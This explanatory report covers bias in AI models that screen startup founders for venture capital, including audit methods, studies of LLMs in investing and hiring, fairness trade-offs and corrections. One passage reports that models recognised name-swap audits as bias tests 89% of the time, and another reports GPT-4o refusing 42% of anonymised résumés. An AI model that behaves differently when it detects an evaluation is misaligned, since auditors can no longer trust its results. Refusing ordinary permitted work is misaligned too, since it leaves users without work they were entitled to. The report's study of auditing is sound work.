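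A more immediate option under existing US law is to challenge false claims of neutrality instead of the bias itself. In December 2024, the FTC took action against IntelliVision for advertising its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias without adequate evidence. A vendor that made the same claim about founder scores could face a similar case.

VC firms also have legal duties to the people whose money they invest. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules prohibit fund managers from misleading their investors, and managers can break these rules through carelessness alone. In March 2024, the SEC fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. Diane told her limited partners that her model was objective without ever checking, so her ignorance might count against her. But a founder she rejected couldn't sue under these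 rules, because only the SEC can enforce them.

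## Testing investment models for bias and correcting them

Diane, the invented investor who told her limited partners that her model was objective, could have tested that claim by submitting the same application under different names, comparing the model's results for men and women, or comparing what it scores highly with what predicts success. A biased model can pass any one of these tests.

### Three tests and what they miss

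A name-swap audit is much easier to run on a model than on investors, because a firm can submit the same application under many names and compare the scores immediately.

However, the audit only detects reactions to names. The earlier model that scored founders by school alone would pass because it doesn't use names, even though it selected 40% of the men and 10% of the women. Names are also an imprecise signal. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentFairBench* that names chosen to suggest race also suggest social class.

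LLMs are also harder to test because they can give the same pitch a different score each time. Morla and colleagues describe a mistake in their earlier draft. They divided the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six groups by the difference between two runs of the same application, and took the ratio of about 2.4 as a sign of substantial bias. But if scores vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the highest and lowest of six scores differ by 2.53 points on average and two scores differ by 1.13, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even without bias.

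Comparing the model's results across groups of real applicants can reveal the effect of proxies, because a gap shows up whatever caused it. The simplest comparison is of selection rates, but a gap in those may reflect real differences between the companies. A firm can account for this by comparing error rates among companies with the same outcome, such as the share of eventual successes in each group that the model rejected. To do this, the firm needs to know how the companies it rejected would have done, and it needs to measure success by something other than investors' own decisions.

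Successes are also rare. Chen and colleagues put the real success rate at about 1.9%, although they set it at 9% in their benchmark to get steadier results. At 1.9%, 1,000 companies led by women would include 19 successes. If the model approved about half of those 19, the margin of error on that approval rate would be about 22 percentage points in either direction, so the firm could detect only a very large bias.

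The firm can also compare the model's weights with what predicts success. In the first worked example, a degree from a listed university had a weight of 1.0. Suppose the same kind of model, trained to predict revenue instead, gives the degree a weight of only 0.3. If the firm used that weight and left the others unchanged, the founder with a listed degree, an earlier sale and five new engineers would drop from 0.62 to 0.45 and miss the cut-off of 0.5. Lyonnet and Stern compared French investors' choices with predicted success in a similar way. Cassion and colleagues measured how much funding models relied on gender, but not whether gender predicted success.

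This test needs a good measure of success, and it can miss bias spread in small amounts across many proxies. It is also of little use for an LLM, which has billions of weights and no single weight that represents a university degree.

### Identical pitches from different founders

LLMs learn mostly from general text rather than records of deals. A bias in their answers may come from what people have written about founders, or from later training meant to make the models behave well. This bias need not match the bias in any firm's past investments.

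In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) told models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic to act as experienced venture capitalists. Each model read a short pitch, decided whether to invest, and named an amount in euros. The main pitch was for an AI language-learning tool with a working prototype and some early users. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed.

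The names suggested a man or a woman of White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma origin. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the others were Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology. This gave 216 founders, and each model judged each founder 25 times. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls to the models in total.

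Elite graduates received more money in all 16 model-runs, each of which is one model's answers to the main pitch on one date. The table gives the results for September 2026, with most gaps in standard deviations (SD) because some models' amounts vary much more than others'.

| Model | Extra for elite graduates, euros | Extra for elite graduates, SD | Extra for women, SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12,966 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
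| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24,987 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21,051 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 75,055 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Large | 19,691 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36,709 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

The elite premium did not depend on the product. In October 2026, six models judged six pitches, including one for logistics software and one for a second-hand children's clothing site. The premium was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

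Women also received more than men in all 16 runs, by between 0.07 and 0.54 standard deviations. The results for origin were much less stable. In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more than founders with White American names, but a year later it no longer gave them more. It also favoured Roma names, by 0.24 standard deviations in 2025 and 0.17 a year later. Each origin had only three names per gender, and in 13 of the 16 runs, leaving out a single name could reverse the direction of a small origin effect. ChatGPT had generated the names, and nobody checked which origin people would associate with them. The study is therefore weak evidence about ethnic bias.

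The elite premium may be fair, and Facchini doesn't claim otherwise. The pitch gave almost no other information about the founder, so a model could reasonably have treated the degree as a sign of ability. *Prestige over merit* (2025) found that LLMs reviewing academic papers also penalised authors without a prestigious affiliation, and counted this as bias when the affiliation carries no information about the work. For startups, the best evidence that the premium is too large is Lyonnet and Stern's finding that French investors overvalued elite schools.

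An audit that changed only names would have found that all these models favour women. But the models also reward elite universities, so their effect on real applicants could be different. In the earlier invented pool, 40% of the men and 10% of the women had attended an elite school. An older Mistral model rated women 0.07 standard deviations higher than men, and elite graduates 0.23 higher than others. Because the share of elite graduates is 30 percentage points higher among the men, the elite-school effect would raise their average rating by about 0.07 more than the women's, cancelling the women's advantage.

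Facchini was mainly interested in how long an audit remains valid. Of the four models from 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Its elite premium had fallen by about a fifth, from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. That fall alone did not pass the strictest statistical test, but the model's overall pattern of preferences also changed, and chance would produce a change that large only about once in 200 times. Claude's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, which could be due to a change by Anthropic or ordinary variation between runs. In October 2026, Google began to answer requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A VC firm that relies on a provider's model should therefore record which version produced each score and repeat its audit when the version changes.

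A bias can also move to a part of the decision that an auditor doesn't measure. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave the graduates it funded about €30,000 more than the other founders it funded. Its successor funded elite graduates 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have thought that the bias had shrunk by two-thirds.

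In 11 of the 16 runs, the model funded every founder, which no VC firm does. Most of the results are therefore about how much founders get rather than who gets funded.

*Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?* (Botelho and Wang, 2026) also examined rankings. GPT models carried out 26,000 evaluations of pitches that were identical except for the founder's name. The models did not systematically give founders from underrepresented groups lower scores. They avoided ranking these founders last, but didn't make them more likely to win. If a firm meets only the top three of ten founders, one who moves from tenth to ninth place still gets no meeting, but an auditor who compares average ranks would mistake the move for an advantage.

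In further experiments, Botelho and Wang gave GPT the pitches together with comments that imitated a biased human evaluator. GPT corrected open prejudice more readily than bias phrased as neutral business criticism, and its corrections were limited. This matters for firms that use LLMs to summarise partners' call notes. An LLM might discount a note that a founder is unsuitable because she is a woman, but accept a note that she "lacks commercial drive", even if the same prejudice lies behind both.

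### Audits of LLMs in hiring

Researchers have audited LLMs more often in hiring than in investing, and recent audits mostly find that the models favour women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of candidates who differed only in their names. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, selected White candidates for a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often than Black candidates, and men 1.92 points more often than women. None of the 13 newer models clearly favoured White candidates, and nine favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points. Of the 12 newer models tested for gender bias, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and two showed no clear gap.

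Gao and colleagues think the cause is the later training that developers use to make models behave well. If so, the bias of a current LLM depends on its developer's choices as well as the text it learned from. The direction of the bias can also depend on what the auditor measures. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) found that most of the older models they tested were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but offered the women less pay.

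An audit's result may also depend on how the auditor presents the candidates. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 LLMs judge requests for charitable aid. The models favoured ethnic minorities when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some minorities when ranking requests side by side. When dividing $10,000 between requests that differed only in the name, they mostly split it equally, with a gap of $36 between ethnic groups. The gap was $121 when the requests also differed in content, which made the test harder to recognise.

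In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage but did not find it. None of their 36 planned comparisons across five models showed a clear difference by race or gender, although the rankings in lending and triage were not precise enough to rule out a small penalty.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that the models could recognise an obvious audit. When four applications differed only in the name, or only in a hobby, the models ranked them all equal. When the researchers asked what such a request was for, the models labelled it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The first candidate on a list also gained 0.11 places, about as much as the largest effect of race or gender. An auditor should therefore vary the order of the candidates and mix the test cases with applications of different quality.

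The bias can reverse when the résumé has no name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, hobbies, volunteering and club activities typical of different groups to invented résumés for jobs in Singapore. The 18 LLMs they tested could infer gender and ethnicity very accurately from these details, and tended to favour details associated with Chinese and White men. Some of the details, such as a robotics club, may have looked relevant to the job, so the preference wasn't necessarily for men as such. Still, a model could favour both women's names and men's hobbies, and a name-swap audit would detect only the preference for women's names.

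A small preference matters if software acts on it automatically. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested six models built to make automatic decisions. Five of them favoured women slightly, and replacing a man with a woman changed between 1% and 3.5% of the decisions. In another test, the models had to guess a child's gender from a neutral phrase. One gave "girl" an average probability of 59%, but chose "girl" over "boy" 89% of the time. A VC firm's cut-off can magnify a small difference in scores in the same way.

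These audits suggest that a current LLM is unlikely to mark founders down just for having a woman's name. They provide little evidence about a model that a firm trains on its own deals, because that model doesn't go through the same later training.

### Five corrections compared

| Correction | What it repairs | Main cost | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different label | Direct copying of funding decisions | Better data, which is scarce or slow to arrive | Bias of lenders, customers and later investors |
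| Removing proxies | Gaps that those features cause | Some accuracy | Bias in the label, and clues in free text |
| Equalising rates | The gap in one chosen measure | Gaps in other measures, and legal risk | Poor ranking of founders within each group |
| Funding some low-scored companies | Missing outcomes | Money and years of waiting | Unequal treatment after the investment |
| Human review | Mistakes that reviewers notice | Staff time | Reviewers' own bias, and rejections they never see |

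Changing the label helps most when companies can achieve the new outcome without investors, as the earlier example of 1,000 startups showed. A firm that uses a ready-made LLM has no label to change. It can ask the LLM whether a company will find customers instead of whether investors would back it, but the LLM may give the same weight to a Harvard degree either way.

Removing proxies only slightly reduced the accuracy of Fu and colleagues' loan models. For an LLM, the obvious first step is to remove the name. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this on Japanese résumés in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. Together, the five LLMs they tested scored women 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, while removing the name almost eliminated the gap. But GPT-4o refused to process 42% of the résumés once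 a privacy filter had replaced the names. Removing only a field that states the candidate's gender is less effective. In Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), this reduced models' preference for women but didn't end it, probably because the names remained.

Hiding names could leave women worse off. If an LLM favours women's names but also favours hobbies and universities more common among men, hiding the names removes only the preference that helps women. A firm should compare the results for real applicants before and after it hides names.

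### Why equal rates can conflict

A firm can also leave the model as it is and set separate cut-offs for men and women, but it then has to choose which measure to equalize. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 160 of the 800 companies led by men would succeed with funding (20%), and 20 of the 200 led by women (10%). Among the companies led by men, the model selects 75% of those that would succeed and 10% of those that would fail. That makes 120 + 64 = 184 companies, or 23% of those led by men, and 65% of the 184 would succeed. The table shows what happens when the firm sets the women's cut-off to match each of these figures in turn.

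| What the firm makes equal | Women selected | Share of women selected | Share of successes selected | Share of failures selected | Success rate of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 46 | 23% | 85% | 16% | 37% |
| Error rates | 33 | 16.5% | 75% | 10% | 45% |
| Success rates of those selected | 20 | 10% | 65% | 4% | 65% |
| Men, for comparison | n/a | 23% | 75% | 10% | 65% |

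Better software wouldn't remove the conflict. Within each group,

odds of success among those selected = odds of success in the group × (share of successes selected ÷ share of failures selected)

For men this is 160/640 × 7.5 = 1.875, or 120 successes to 64 failures. If women have the same error rates, the factor is still 7.5, but their starting odds are 20/180, which gives 0.83, or 15 successes to 18 failures. All the measures can match only if both groups succeed equally often.

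The right choice depends on why women's companies succeed less often. If later investors and customers treat them worse, equal selection rates make up for some of that. If women more often choose sectors with few big successes, equal selection rates lead the firm to fund weaker companies. In the example, moving from equal error rates to equal selection rates adds 13 companies led by women, of which two succeed. The firm's data usually can't show which explanation is right. Selection rates are easy to measure, but the other columns require outcomes, which a firm doesn't have for companies nobody funded.

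Separate cut-offs also treat founders differently because of a protected attribute. In the United States, a firm that set cut-offs by ethnicity would risk a legal claim like the one that ended Fearless Fund's contest.

### Paying to learn about rejected companies

Employers can explore through interviews, and a VC firm could do so by funding a random sample of the companies below its cut-off. If it picks one in fifty, it can count each of those companies as fifty when it retrains the model. Of the five corrections, only this one shows how rejected companies would have done with the firm's money.

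The difficulty is the number of investments it takes. Suppose that 4% of the rejected companies led by women would succeed with funding, compared with 2% of those led by men. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the firm would need to fund about 1,140 companies in each group. A more common outcome requires fewer, so if the firm looked at three-year survival, and the rates were 60% and 50%, about 385 in each group would be enough. At $100,000 each, those 770 investments would still cost $77 million. Most VC firms could not do this alone, but a large accelerator that makes many small investments might manage it over several years, or several firms could pool their results.

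### What human review can catch

*DealsFlow* (Tang, Carson and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM screening system at Sapphire Capital Partners, a UK fund manager. The LLM rates each company in six categories, and ordinary code combines the ratings. The founders' rating has the highest weight, 2 out of a total of 9, which the developers agreed with the fund's investment committee. The code limits the ratings for market, finances, sales progress and distinctiveness when no outside source supports them, but it doesn't limit the founders' rating in this way because that is a matter of judgement. The category most open to bias therefore has the most influence and lacks one of the system's main safeguards.

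In a trial with 20 applications, analysts found that 70% of the system's reports needed at least one correction. A person must approve every investment, but the system can automatically reject a company if its score is too low. Anyone who overrides a recommendation has to give a written reason, which creates a useful record but also makes it easier to agree with the system than to disagree. The reviewers in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment already followed moderately biased advice almost exactly.

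Review would be more useful if it included rejected companies. Partners could assess a random sample of them each month before seeing the model's scores. They would need to apply the same criteria to every company, because inconsistent assessment leads investors to overlook promising startups led by women, according to IGC's *Laying the groundwork for an equitable startup ecosystem*. The sample would show where the partners and the model disagree, but if the model learned its bias from the same partners, they will probably agree with its rejections.
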